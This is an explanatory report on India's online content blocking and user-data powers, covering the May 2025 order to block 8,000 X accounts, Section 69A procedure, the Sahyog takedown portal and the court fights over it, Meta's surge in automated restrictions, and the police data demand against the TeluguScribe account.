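X announced on 8 May that the Indian government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts, under threat of fines and prison for its local staff. The Week's *X says it blocked 8,000 accounts in India after govt's executive orders* (2025) reported that the list included international news organisations and prominent users. X said the government had in most cases not specified which posts broke the law, and had given no evidence or justification for many of the accounts. DW reported that X disagreed with the demands but began hiding the accounts from users in India.

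The figure of 8,000 accounts comes from X, the best source for orders it received. Global Voices described these as accounts on YouTube, Meta and X that originated from Pakistan, but X's statement covered only its own platform and was not limited to Pakistani accounts.

The government has confirmed that it issued blocking orders, but its figures measure different things. A minister told parliament in the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Efficacy of Various Media Units* (2025) that the ministry had ordered the blocking of over 1,400 URLs during the operation. A URL can be a single post or a whole account. Storyboard18's *Operation Sindoor* (2025) cites unnamed sources who put the rate at more than 1,000 removals a day. At that rate, the total would have passed 1,400 on the second day, so presumably most of the orders came from other parts of the government, such as the IT ministry.

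The ministry's fact-check unit also monitored social media during the fighting and sent platforms links to posts it had judged false. The unit checks claims about the central government by asking the government's own departments, which works well for a forged order from the army chief but badly for a disputed claim about how many aircraft India lost.

### How Section 69A works

Section 69A lets the central government block online material only on these grounds: the sovereignty and integrity of India, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and preventing incitement to certain offences related to these. The list does not include falsehood or "national interest". The Week's *Multiple social media URLs accounts blocked for working against national interest* (2025) reports that the information ministry used the phrase "national interest" when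 it told a parliamentary committee why it had blocked accounts.

The government set out the procedure in the Blocking Rules of 2009, which the Centre for Internet & Society reproduces. Each ministry or state government names a nodal officer to send requests to Delhi. The request form has fields for the web address, a screenshot and the legal ground. A member of the public can complain to a nodal officer but can't apply to Delhi directly.

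In Delhi a Designated Officer, who must be at least a joint secretary, puts the request to a committee. The officer chairs it, and the other members come from the law, home and information ministries and the national computer emergency team. The officer must try to identify the "person or intermediary" hosting the material and give them at least 48 hours to reply. The committee then makes a written recommendation, and the secretary of the IT department approves or rejects the request. The process may take no more than seven working days. Since 2021 the information ministry has also been able to issue blocking orders, according to Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026).

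In an emergency the secretary can order a block without hearing anyone, after recording the reasons in writing. The Designated Officer must bring the case to the committee within 48 hours, and if the secretary then decides against the block, the platform must restore the material. If a platform disobeys a blocking order, the penalty can be up to seven years in prison. A separate Review Committee must meet at least every two months and can cancel unlawful orders. Both committees consist of officials, so a judge reviews a block only if somebody sues.

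Rule 16 requires "strict confidentiality" about requests, complaints and the action taken on them. The government has relied on it to withhold orders even from the people it blocks. *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking* (2026), by the digital rights group SFLC.in, argues that officials also exploit the word "or" in "person or intermediary" by notifying the platform but not the author. The group asked the Supreme Court in February 2025 to strike the rule down or read "or" as "and". Two judges observed that March that an identifiable user should get notice, according to Newsreel Asia's *Court Says Social Media Users Must Be Heard Before Blocking Posts* (2025). The case was still pending in mid-2026.

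The Supreme Court upheld Section 69A in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* largely because of these safeguards, but the Karnataka High Court later upheld orders against whole accounts and held that notifying the platform was enough. Verfassungsblog objects that the section covers only existing information, while blocking an account also bans its owner's future posts. The Delhi High Court went further in June 2026 and ruled that the government can block an entire platform, according to *Social media platforms can be blocked in entirety under Section 69A* (Jha, 2026).

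### Which posts the measures reached

The case for blocking is strongest for posts that reveal military movements, because showing where a convoy is can get soldiers killed. Maharashtra Cyber, however, said it was removing *fake* news about army movements. A false location can cause panic but doesn't reveal where troops are. The information ministry's description of its 1,400 URLs lists false or misleading news, "anti-India" news, communally sensitive material and content inciting people against the armed forces, but not accurate military information.

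Officials mainly targeted false news, but they pursued it unevenly. They could have a post removed within hours, while complaints about a television report go first to the broadcaster, then to an industry body and only then to the government. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that the government had made some effort to counter misinformation from Pakistan but had done little about divisive campaigns by mainstream Indian broadcasters.

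The ministry said the communally sensitive content it blocked came mostly from accounts based in Pakistan. It may have been right to block them, since Indian police can't arrest people in Pakistan. However, the 64 hate speech events took place in India. Human Rights Watch said that officials ignored the threat to Muslims while some sought criminal action against people who criticised the government's security failures.

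Human Rights Watch reported that Haryana police arrested Ali Khan Mahmudabad, a Muslim academic, on 18 May over Facebook posts. He had written about the suffering that war causes, and had called it ironic that Hindu nationalists praised a Muslim officer, Colonel Sofia Qureshi, while other Muslims suffered from the BJP's hatred. He got bail three days later. Vijay Shah, a BJP minister, had called the same colonel a "terrorist's sister", but the authorities filed a complaint against him only after the courts intervened. Human Rights Watch also reported cases against satirists and the brief blocking of some independent media outlets and commentators.

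The day after X disclosed and criticized the blocking orders, users in India could no longer see the company account that had published the statement. Storyboard18's *X's Global Affairs account withheld in India* reported that a notice on the account cited a legal demand. The account had not revealed troop positions or insulted a religion, so it is hard to see which ground in Section 69A could have justified blocking it.

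### Speed and missing reasons

The government had good reason to act quickly. CENJOWS cites the fake order to retreat as proof that India needs a single system to deal with such attacks. The ordinary procedure can take seven working days, longer than the fighting lasted, and even the minimum 48-hour notice would have taken up half the conflict. Notice would also have given the owner of a hostile propaganda account time to open another. But people quickly exposed the fake recording, which suggests that a prompt correction is sometimes enough.

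Speed doesn't explain why the government left the offending posts out of its orders. Even in an emergency, the rules require officials to look at a sample of the material and record their reasons. Officials should therefore already have had a link and a screenshot for each of the 8,000 accounts, and could have attached them to the orders. X could then have spotted a news agency or a mistyped account name on the list before it blocked anyone.

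The scale of the orders also makes the later check harder. If the government issued all 8,000 under the emergency rule in one batch, which is not certain, a committee working nonstop for 48 hours would have had about 22 seconds per account. That might be enough to confirm that an account had posted a particular fake video, but not to judge a news organisation's whole output.

Urgency also does not justify keeping a block in place after a ceasefire. In July 2025, users in India lost access to the X accounts of Reuters, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World and China's Global Times. According to JURIST's *Press freedom group urges transparency after India allegedly blocks global news outlets*, an IT ministry official denied that any new order had been issued and called the block a mistaken, delayed response to the May orders. If so, the wartime orders were still in effect two months after the conflict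 ended. The 2009 rules set no expiry date for a block.

### Getting an account back

Some of the blocked accounts returned. X's Global Affairs account was soon visible again, according to SabrangIndia's *Following executive order from government, X asked to block 8000 accounts* (2025), and Human Rights Watch described the media blocks as brief, which implies that those outlets came back too. There is no public count of how many of the 8,000 accounts returned. X said that Indian law limited what it could do and urged the people affected to go to court themselves, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *X Pushes Back Against Indian Government’s Censorship Orders* (2025).

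Two later cases show how users have contested blocks. Sandeep Singh, a self-described social worker, learned from X on 19 March 2026 that the government had blocked his account. Eight days later the IT ministry asked him to prove his identity. He sued, and the ministry offered him a committee hearing on 15 April. In *Sandeep Singh v. Union of India* (2026), the Delhi High Court judge told the committee to identify the offending posts at that hearing and have X restore the account once X had hidden them. A week earlier, in *Kumar Nayan v. Union of India* (2026), the same judge had also told the ministry to give the user the blocking order.

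This is a sensible compromise, because the government keeps the disputed posts offline while everything else returns. The Supreme Court did much the same in August 2026 for the Gujarat branch of the opposition Aam Aadmi Party, according to *Supreme Court Directs Meta To Restore AAP Gujarat's Facebook, Instagram Pages* (Bakshi, 2026). But it takes a lawsuit, which would be harder to bring for a Pakistani journalist or a foreign broadcaster on the list of 8,000.

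A court order may not keep an account online either. The person behind the X account Nehr_Who?, which had about 250,000 followers, won a similar order on 6 April 2026 and got the account back two days later, but says the government never gave him the blocking order. The information ministry had the account blocked again on 27 July. According to his petition, officials at the committee hearing asked about his political views and told him he was "masquerading as an Indian citizen". *Delhi High Court seeks Centre's stand on blocking of 'Nehr_Who?' X account* (Jha, 2026) reports that in September a judge read the blocking order and asked why the account holder couldn't have it, since everything in it was already public. The government's lawyer replied that such orders are confidential.

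## The Sahyog takedown portal and the court fight over due process

Requests to block content under Section 69A go to Delhi, where a committee normally considers them. State and city police can avoid that step by using Section 79(3)(b) of the same Act. Maharashtra Cyber did so after the Nagpur riot, and Telangana's police cited Section 79(3) when they wrote to X about the Gudimalkapur clash. In October 2024 the Home Ministry opened Sahyog, an online portal for sending these notices. By mid-2026 officials were issuing more than a thousand takedown orders a day, most through the portal. The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether the law allows this.

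### Safe harbour and the 2015 ruling

Section 79 gives platforms safe harbour, so a court will not normally hold Facebook liable because one of its users called for an attack on a shrine. Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform loses this protection if it does not quickly remove unlawful content after it gains "actual knowledge" of the content or the government notifies it. The section does not require removal, so the platform can leave the post up, but it may then have to defend itself in court alongside the author.

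In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a platform need act only on a court order or a government notification (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A letter from someone who claims that a post is illegal therefore does not give the platform "actual knowledge". The court also limited the exception to the grounds on which the Constitution lets the state restrict speech, such as public order. But it did not set a procedure for officials to follow before they notify a platform, and much of the later litigation is about that omission.

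### From an officer's form to a blocked post

According to Sahyog user manuals obtained by the news site The Wire, an officer picks a legal provision and a platform, then enters the address of a post or uploads a list of addresses. The officer must select at least one reason why the material is unlawful but doesn't have to attach evidence. The manuals list 40 nodal officers, including representatives of every state police force and of ministries such as finance and rural development.

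A platform can ask for more information or explain why it will not comply. The explanation goes to the authorised officer, who can close the request or insist on removal. Under the manual, a platform that did not respond within 36 hours got a show-cause notice, a formal demand to explain itself. Twelve hours later the officer could upload a First Information Report (FIR), the document that opens a police investigation. The manual predates February 2026, when the government cut the removal deadline to three hours.

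The manuals do not count the person who wrote the post among the portal's "stakeholders". How much that person learns about a takedown depends on the platform. Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why* reports that X told Prashanth Rangaswamy, a film critic in Tamil Nadu, that the IT ministry had asked it to block his satirical post. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi, lost a video about caste quotas for women legislators without learning who had requested its removal. Meta says it usually tells users which authority sent a request, but does not do so in India and six other places, mainly because of "legal obligations and regulatory considerations".

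This secrecy makes it hard for users to tell a government order from a company's mistake. In May 2026, Meta blocked a reel showing the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi with Tamil Nadu's new chief minister, citing India's IT Rules. Meta restored it after an outcry, and the IT ministry said the company had made an internal error, Alt News (2026) reported. A user with fewer followers would have received the same notice but had nobody to ask about it.

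Platforms also differ in how closely they check the notices. Meta has connected its software to Sahyog and can remove a post without separate human review once an official enters it, according to Dureja, in *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*. If Meta later agrees that it should not have removed a post, it asks the government for an unblocking order before restoring it, The Wire reported, citing The Hindu. YouTube has staff who read requests before complying, according to an opinion piece in Mathrubhumi (2026). X reportedly refuses police notices when it thinks the content is lawful.

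Takedown notices can contain very little detail. In April 2026, the Goa police's cybercrime department sent a one-page complaint accusing an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers of defaming the chief minister and other prominent people. The complaint did not identify any posts. The account is now blocked in India.

### Officer ranks, reasons and the three-hour deadline

The government has changed the rules for these notices twice since Sahyog opened. In October 2025 it limited who could send them to senior civil servants of at least joint secretary rank, or a director where no joint secretary is available, and police officers of at least deputy inspector general rank. Each notice must give reasons, including its legal basis, and the exact address of the material. Every month, an official of at least Secretary rank must check that the notices were necessary and proportionate.

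In February 2026 the government cut the deadline for removal from 36 hours to three. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026) compared the old and new wording and found smaller changes, including that authorisation must now be in writing and that a police force may have several authorised officers. The rule covers content that threatens public order or incites an offence, and anything else that any Indian law prohibits. That last category seems broader than the Supreme Court allowed in 2015.

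Some police appear to ignore the limit on rank. The freelance journalist Sachin Gupta received two notices through X, both of which he says came from inspectors, several ranks below a deputy inspector general. One concerned a video of a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at Darul Uloom Deoband, a famous Islamic seminary. Police said the other post, about Hindu pilgrims who had blocked a highway, promoted violence. Gupta said senior officers in both districts told him they knew nothing about the notices (Singh, 2026, *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*).

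The Deoband video shows why inflammatory content is hard to handle. The announcement could well provoke Muslims, so police have reason to worry about it spreading. But it also warns the seminary and the public of the activist's plans, and Gupta was reporting it. He argued that officials should act against people who make hate speech, not those who expose it.

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group, objected that the new deadline would "eliminate any meaningful human review" and push platforms towards automated removal. In a statement published in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), it also complained that the person who wrote the post often gets neither a copy of the notice nor a hearing. The government justified the change by saying that unlawful material spreads quickly. That is true of a call to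 gather at a mosque, which may do all its damage in three hours, but much less true of a joke about a chief minister.

A further draft amendment would require platforms to follow the government's advisories, guidelines and standard operating procedures, as well as its notices, to keep their safe harbour. It would also hold ordinary users who comment on current affairs to the same code of ethics as news publishers. The IT ministry asked for comments by 29 April 2026, and Human Rights Watch urged it to withdraw the draft. News reports in November still cited the February amendment as the source of platforms' takedown duties, which suggests that the draft had not yet taken effect.

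*Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) reports that on 10 October 2026 the IT ministry sent Meta an advisory asking it to ensure that its recommendation algorithms did not favour a narrow set of narratives. Under the draft's section on advisories, Meta could have lost its legal protection for ignoring such an advisory.

### X's case in the Karnataka High Court

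X challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court in 2025. It argued that Section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its immunity and gives officials no power to order removals, a power Parliament placed in Section 69A with safeguards. X also argued that the government had created Sahyog by executive action, without a law authorising it, Scroll.in reported. News organisations joined the case and objected that neither the Act nor the rules define "unlawful information", so a cautious platform will remove anything an official complains about.

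According to SFLC.in, the government replied that the portal merely helps agencies and platforms work together against unlawful content. On this view, a notice only informs the platform, which remains free to refuse.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025 in a 351-page judgment. He held that the rule on notices was neither vague nor arbitrary and imposed a valid duty of care on platforms, according to *Due Diligence over Due Process?* (Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey). He called Sahyog "an instrument of public good". *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil* (Bose, 2025) reported that he also said social media could not remain in "anarchic freedom" and refused to apply American free-speech law.

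He also found that *Shreya Singhal* did not settle the matter, because it concerned 2011 rules that the government had since replaced. Tech Policy Press reported that he also found that X, as a foreign company, could not claim the constitutional right to free speech.

The first finding is the weaker one. The Supreme Court interpreted both the section and the rules in 2015, and Parliament has not changed that part of the section. New rules can't give officials a power that the Act withholds. SFLC.in made a similar point and also complained that the judge had not answered important arguments by the news organisations. The second finding may be right about X, but it doesn't help the government against Indian journalists and comedians, who can claim the right themselves.

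X's position also has a weakness, because the 2015 ruling expressly mentions government notifications as well as court orders. That makes it hard to argue that officials may never notify a platform outside Section 69A. X has a stronger argument that these notices work like orders, since a platform that refuses one risks losing its immunity and, under the Sahyog manual, facing a police case. The judge compared the portal to a "digital post office", according to the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a law school publication. That comparison describes the delivery of a notice, but not the show-cause notice and the FIR that may follow.

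### The appeals and the Supreme Court's stay

X appealed to a larger bench of the same court. To rebut the judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law, X disclosed that it had complied with 26,641 (91%) of the 29,118 government removal requests it received between January and June 2025, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. DigiPub News India Foundation, an association of digital news outlets, also appealed.

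In Mumbai, the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani had brought their own challenges in the Bombay High Court. The central government asked the Supreme Court to take over all four cases. On 22 July 2026 a bench led by Chief Justice Surya Kant halted the High Court proceedings while it considered the request (Bar and Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). The bench was due to return to the request on 10 August. *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026) reports that on 11 September the High Court adjourned the two Mumbai petitions without setting a new date.

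It makes sense for one court to hear all the cases, since two High Courts could reach opposite conclusions about a national system. But the stay paused only the lawsuits, and the delay favours the government because officials can keep sending notices through the portal while no court examines whether the law allows them to.

In a case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court directed X to join the portal, and on 14 August X asked the court to change that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). The Gujarat case is not one of the four that the Supreme Court halted.

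In October, Supreme Court judges hearing a case about child abuse material said they expected much more from Sahyog than it could yet do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). Their remarks don't decide the due process question, because communal posts are much harder to judge than images of child abuse.

### From thousands of requests to millions of removals

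Published takedown counts measure different things. Mathrubhumi reports 24,300 takedown requests in 2025, almost double the year before, and credits an unnamed internet freedom report. That can't be the total for all platforms, because X alone reported more in half a year. Dureja counts orders, citing figures that The Indian Express obtained. The government counts URLs, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). Meta counts the pieces of content it restricted on Facebook and Instagram.

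| Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to October 2025 | 2,312 | Orders to 19 platforms through Sahyog |
| January to June 2025 | 29,118 | Government removal requests to X |
| January to June 2025 | 28,000 | Items Meta restricted in India |
| July to December 2025 | 41,400 | Items Meta restricted in India |
| January to June 2026 | 5.44 million | Items Meta restricted in India |
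| March to July 2026 | 195,000 | Orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube |
| March to July 2026 | 298,000 | URLs that officials sent for takedown |

Meta's content restrictions in India in the first half of 2026 were 194 times the total a year earlier. Only Indonesia had more. Meta said most of the restrictions reflected automated compliance, not a matching rise in orders, according to Zahra in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*.

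The government's figures support this. Officials sent platforms 298,000 URLs between March and July. Even if every one had gone to Meta by the end of June, they would account for only about 5% of the 5.44 million items Meta restricted. The February rules also require platforms to find and block identical copies of content that officials have already flagged, so one notice about a popular reel could lead platforms to remove thousands of reposts.

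The new rules took effect on 20 February. If nearly all the restrictions came after that date, Meta restricted about 41,500 items a day, roughly as many as in the previous six months combined. The large student protests in Delhi began in June and peaked in July, so they explain few of the restrictions.

Orders also increased. Officials sent about six a day through Sahyog in its first year and about 1,275 a day between March and July 2026. Part of that rise probably came from police moving to the portal from other channels. The Home Ministry had already counted 111,185 items blocked under Section 79(3)(b) by March 2025, when Sahyog was carrying only a few notices a day.

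Meta's connection to Sahyog cannot explain the jump on its own, because it came earlier. Lawyers for Facebook and WhatsApp said that work on the connection was already under way, according to an April 2025 order (Delhi High Court, 2025). The government says the link was set up in 2025 at Meta's request. According to Meta's *India*, the company restricted only 41,400 items in the second half of that year, more than half of them following court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians. The rule on copies most likely caused the jump, with the shorter deadline and the rise in notices adding to it.

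Meta has not said how many of the 5.44 million items were copies. Its software may also remove or restrict posts because they contain particular words. Instagram repeatedly removed an Alt News post that mentioned Burhan Wani, a Kashmiri militant, and restricted one of the outlet's fact-checks, apparently because it contained the word "Khalistani". Alt News asked Meta whether it kept a list of forbidden words and got no reply. In August 2026 the government made almost the same complaint about how Meta handled the term "pro-Khalistan".

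Removing every copy of a fabricated video is a sensible way to stop it, since people would otherwise upload it again within minutes. But this also repeats any mistake in the original notice. Software that compares only the video can't detect when a repost's caption explains that it was fake.

### Could people check the notices?

In August, the government's fact-check unit called the Indian Express article misleading, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). The unit calculated that Indians produce 78,703 pieces of content on Meta's platforms every 68 seconds, the average time between orders, and argued that one of them might well be unlawful. That is plausible as an average, but it does not show that officials correctly identified the unlawful posts.

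The unit also said that most of the content flagged by the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre, known as I4C, concerned financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. But I4C sent about 51,000 of the 298,000 URLs. State governments sent 244,000, or 82%, and the unit did not say what those were about. The 2026 figures include no count of URLs concerning communal hostility, though Meta lists it among the categories it restricted.

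Those numbers also cast doubt on the claim that a three-hour deadline rules out human review. Officials sent about 1,950 URLs a day to all platforms combined, or about 240 every three hours. At five minutes each, seven reviewers on duty at any time could read them all. Notices arrive in bursts and in many languages, and some need a lawyer, so the real number would be several times higher, but still small for a company with 600 million users in India. Reviewers would need to check only the originals, since software could then handle the copies.

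### Notices from an impostor

In autumn 2026 X told two digital rights organisations, IFF and SFLC.in, that it had received notices from Delhi Police asking it to act against the groups' accounts and some of their posts. Both groups went to the Delhi High Court and questioned whether the notices were authentic.

On 6 November X told the court that its internal investigation had found that an unidentified impostor, not the police, had sent them. X had asked the Delhi Police to trace the person. It promised to take no action against either account, and the judge closed the cases, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026).

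The forgery failed partly because X told its two targets about the notices and named the supposed sender, and both targets had lawyers who knew how to challenge a takedown. A Meta user in India would normally have learned only that a legal requirement applied. The three-hour deadline makes such a forgery more likely to succeed, because a platform that calls the police to confirm a notice uses up some of that time.

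The case is also a good argument for Sahyog, because posing as a police force is much harder through a portal with official logins than by email. X had resisted joining the portal. But a login proves only which account sent a notice, not that a deputy inspector general approved it or that anyone watched the video. If someone stole a login, Meta's software would presumably carry out the thief's notices as quickly as genuine ones.

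### What replaces a hearing

The government relies mostly on internal checks in place of the safeguards of Section 69A. A notice must come from a senior officer with written authorisation and must give reasons, and a Secretary reviews the notices every month. These checks are useful because a senior officer who must give reasons is less likely to send a frivolous notice, and the written record could help a court later.

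The monthly review looks weaker in practice. State governments sent nearly 49,000 URLs a month between March and July. An equal split among India's 36 states and union territories would give each about 1,360 to review. At one minute per URL, that is about 23 hours of work a month for one of the state's most senior civil servants, and some states would have far more. A reviewer could check a sample. The government's defence in August mentioned the reviews but did not say how many notices they had overturned.

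The reviewer also belongs to the government that sent the notice and never hears from the author. A ruling that a notice was unjustified may come weeks after a riot, when restoring a correction or a video of police violence does little good. The rule on monthly reviews does not require the Secretary to tell the author the result.

Urgency can justify removing a post before hearing from its author, but not withholding the notice from the author afterwards. Even emergency blocks under Section 69A go to a committee afterwards, and officials could add a similar review to Sahyog without slowing removals. Platforms could forward each notice to the author when they act on it, and a reviewer outside the agency that sent the notice could hear objections within two days.

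Outsiders could also judge the system better if the government published how many notices each agency sends, on what grounds, and how many it withdraws. Journalists from The News Minute and Newslaundry filed a request under India's right-to-information law about notices sent through Sahyog. Surya and Usmani reported in December 2026 that the request had gone unanswered and only one police station had replied to their questions to Delhi Police.

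## The order to identify the people behind TeluguScribe

On 18 April 2026 the intelligence department of the Telangana police ordered X to disclose data about @TeluguScribe, an anonymous account that covers state politics and often attacks the Congress government. Unlike a takedown notice, which removes a post, a data-disclosure order can lead police to the post's author. The department cited the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act (UAPA), India's main anti-terror law. Police had already opened several cases against the account but had never used that law against it, according to The News Minute's *Telangana cops invoke UAPA to get details of TeluguScribe*.

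### What the police asked for

R. Bhaaskaran, a deputy inspector general, wrote to X's legal office in Bastrop, Texas, asking for the account's registration information, usage logs and any other data that could help the investigation, Alt News reported. He accused the account of posting filthy language and doctored videos and photographs that undermined a public figure's dignity and could incite hatred and violence. He also told X not to tolerate such behaviour. Amnesty India objected that he had not identified any specific content, according to The Siasat Daily.

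Registration information usually includes an email address or phone number. Usage logs show when an account connected and from which IP addresses. Police can take the phone number to a mobile operator, or the IP address and time to an internet provider, and ask for the customer's name. If several people post from one account, the logs can expose all of them. The request for "any other" data might cover private messages from sources, though American law generally stops a company like X from giving foreign police the contents of messages without US legal process.

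TeluguScribe denied the allegations and said everything it published was legal. It also said the state had filed almost 70 cases against it in two and a half years. The Wire describes TeluguScribe as amplifying the views of the opposition Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS).

Police already knew of some people connected with TeluguScribe. In October 2024 they had arrested one of its journalists, Gowtham Pothagoni, over a video of a farmer praising the previous chief minister, according to Alt News. A month earlier they had opened a case over videos that a complainant said could set off religious tension, and the outlet removed them. Two later cases described Konatham Dileep, a BRS digital adviser, as TeluguScribe's chief executive or the man running it, according to The News Minute's *BRS' digital adviser slapped with 18 cases in a year*. A Congress official filed the complaint in one of them. But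 in 2024 The News Minute had reported that Dileep had no connection with the account. Police may therefore have wanted data from X as much to confirm whom they suspected as to identify someone unknown.

### After the notice

X did not immediately answer questions from the Committee to Protect Journalists, and there is no public sign that it handed over the data. The account was still posting in July, when it reported that Chief Minister Revanth Reddy was about to visit Delhi for the 73rd time. His chief security officer complained that the account had published a confidential wireless message about the trip. The message contained a minute-by-minute programme, security instructions, the officer's mobile number and the chief minister's blood group, according to The Siasat Daily's *FIR against Telugu Scribe for reporting on CM Revanth's Delhi trip* (2026). Police opened a case the next day.

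TeluguScribe replied that the government was prosecuting it for counting visits. If it published the whole message, the complaint against it has some merit, because counting trips doesn't require a minute-by-minute schedule. The case is also far more specific than the April notice. It names a document and a date, and police cited ordinary offences such as theft, receiving stolen property and endangering life.

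On 8 December, Hindustan Times' *Hyderabad police arrest Konatham Dileep for making fun of Indian Army* (2026) reported that police had arrested Dileep and described him as "associated with Telugu Scribe". They also arrested Harish Reddy, a BRS politician. A BRS member of parliament called both arrests undemocratic, according to the Telugu news outlet Suryaa. Police claim that Dileep is linked to the account, but nothing public shows that this claim rests on data from X.

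### Did the anti-terror law apply?

Section 43F of the UAPA lets an officer investigating an offence under the Act demand information from any company or individual, with written approval from a police superintendent or someone more senior. Parliament added the section in 2008, chiefly to give investigators quick access to financial and digital records in terrorism cases, according to South First's *'Defenders of rights' elsewhere but invokers of UAPA in Telangana* (2026). The section overrides protections in other laws.

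Bhaaskaran had the rank to approve a demand, but it is unclear which offence under the Act he was investigating. The Act defines "unlawful activity" broadly, to include causing "disaffection" against India, but insulting a state politician falls well short of that. Civil society groups pointed out that his letter did not cite a First Information Report (FIR), and South First later reported that police had filed no UAPA case against the account itself. Police may have had a case they did not mention, but if so, they left out a fact X needed to judge whether the demand was lawful.

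Ordinary law already covered the allegations. Police can investigate the promotion of enmity between communities without prior permission, though they need a magistrate's permission to investigate defamation. Refusing a police demand can bring three years in prison under Section 43F of the anti-terror law, compared with about a month under Section 94 of the criminal procedure code. X's staff in India would have reason to worry about the longer sentence.

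A UAPA accusation would be even more serious for the person behind the account. Investigators can take up to 180 days to file charges, and a court must refuse bail if the accusation looks true on its face. Alt News cites the case of Fahad Shah, a Kashmiri editor whom police arrested in 2022 over an article published in 2011 and who spent 21 months in custody before he got bail. Budha Murali, a journalist and former information commissioner, told South First that the government knows such cases may fail but that the accused will have spent months in jail by then.

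The Telangana High Court had tried to restrain the police over online speech. In September 2025 it quashed cases against Shashidhar Goud, an activist whom police had arrested for a retweet, and issued guidelines against frivolous FIRs. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling after the state appealed in February 2026. But the guidelines do little to restrain an officer who writes to a platform without citing an FIR.

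### Ordinary police notices

Section 94 is the usual way to get account data, and Maharashtra Cyber used it after the Nagpur riot. It lets the officer in charge of a police station demand, without a judge's approval, any document or electronic record the officer considers necessary or desirable for an investigation. Under India's 2021 rules for platforms, the company has 72 hours to respond to a lawful order. X's policy is to tell users about requests for their data unless the law forbids it, but Section 94 does not require anyone to tell them.

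In August 2026 the Telangana High Court considered a Section 94 notice about another account, @rajkarsewak. Hyderabad police, who were investigating an attempted murder, had asked X for the account's phone number, email address, devices and IP logs. P. Rajgopal went to court and said police were trying to implicate him. His lawyer argued that the notice already contained the account's details, so X had nothing to add, according to Bar & Bench's *User not named in FIR cited by police* (2026). That argument is weak, because police can learn very little about an account's owner from its name.

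Justice T. Madhavi Devi ruled the day after police issued the notice. She saw no basis for it because the FIR did not refer to Rajgopal in any way. Telangana High Court's *Writ Petition No. 26326 of 2026* (2026) set the notice aside only "in so far as" it treated Rajgopal as involved in the crime, and told police not to take coercive steps against him without a basis and due process. Bar & Bench reported that the court had quashed the notice, which is a little broader than the wording of the order.

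The ruling helps users, but courts should be careful about extending it. Police often ask for account data because they don't yet know whom to name. If an anonymous account had posted the call to gather at Ujjain's Chhatri Chowk, the FIR could have named the account and quoted the post without identifying its owner. Requiring those details would stop speculative requests for account data without protecting organisers of violence.

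Rajgopal also had to sue under his own name, which told police who was fighting to protect the account's data. Anyone behind TeluguScribe who challenged the April notice personally would face the same problem. A court could solve it by letting users file under a pseudonym and give their names only to the judge.

### Interception, traceability and data protection

Indian officials have several other powers over user data, and a judge need not approve the use of any of them.

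| Power | What officials can obtain | Who authorises it | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 94, criminal procedure code | Account records and documents | Officer in charge of a police station, or a court | The section does not require it |
| Section 43F, UAPA | Information relevant to an offence under the Act | Investigating officer, with a superintendent's written approval | The section does not require it |
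| Section 69, IT Act | Communications, and help with decrypting them | Central or state home secretary; senior police in an emergency | No, the rules require secrecy |
| Traceability rule (2021) | The first sender of a message in India | A court, or a home secretary using Section 69 | The rule does not require it |
| Data protection rules (2025) | Personal data that a company holds | Officers the central government designates | Not without official permission, if telling them could harm national security |

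Section 69 allows interception on grounds that include public order and the investigation of any offence, so it is much broader than the blocking power in Section 69A. An interception order lasts up to 60 days, and officials can renew it up to a total of 180 days. In an emergency, police can start intercepting before they have approval, but they must get it within seven working days. A committee of officials reviews the orders every two months. Anyone who refuses to help can face up to seven years in prison.

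An interception order is of little use against WhatsApp, whose end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients read a message. The government responded with the traceability rule, which requires large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message. Officials may use it only for serious matters such as public order, national security and sexual offences, and only if no less intrusive method would work.

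The government has suggested that a service could identify the first sender of a message without reading messages. WhatsApp would turn each message into a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and store the code with the sender's account. If police later found a call to attack a shrine on a phone, WhatsApp would calculate the code for that text and look up who had sent it first.

This method has serious weaknesses. Nobody can know in advance which message will start a riot, so WhatsApp would have to keep a record of every message. A person could defeat the search by changing one letter of the message. The first sender on WhatsApp may have copied the text from Instagram, perhaps to warn relatives. If a message comes from abroad, the first sender inside India counts as the originator under the rule.

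WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, arguing that it would break encryption and violate users' privacy. In April 2024 its lawyer told the judges that the service would leave India if forced to break encryption. The government can cite the killings of 2018 in support of the rule, when crowds in several states killed people after false warnings on WhatsApp about child kidnappers. WhatsApp then limited Indian users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. That slowed rumours without identifying anybody, which makes it a better first step than traceability. Police can also trace a message back from phone to phone, which is slow but doesn't require a record of everyone else's messages.

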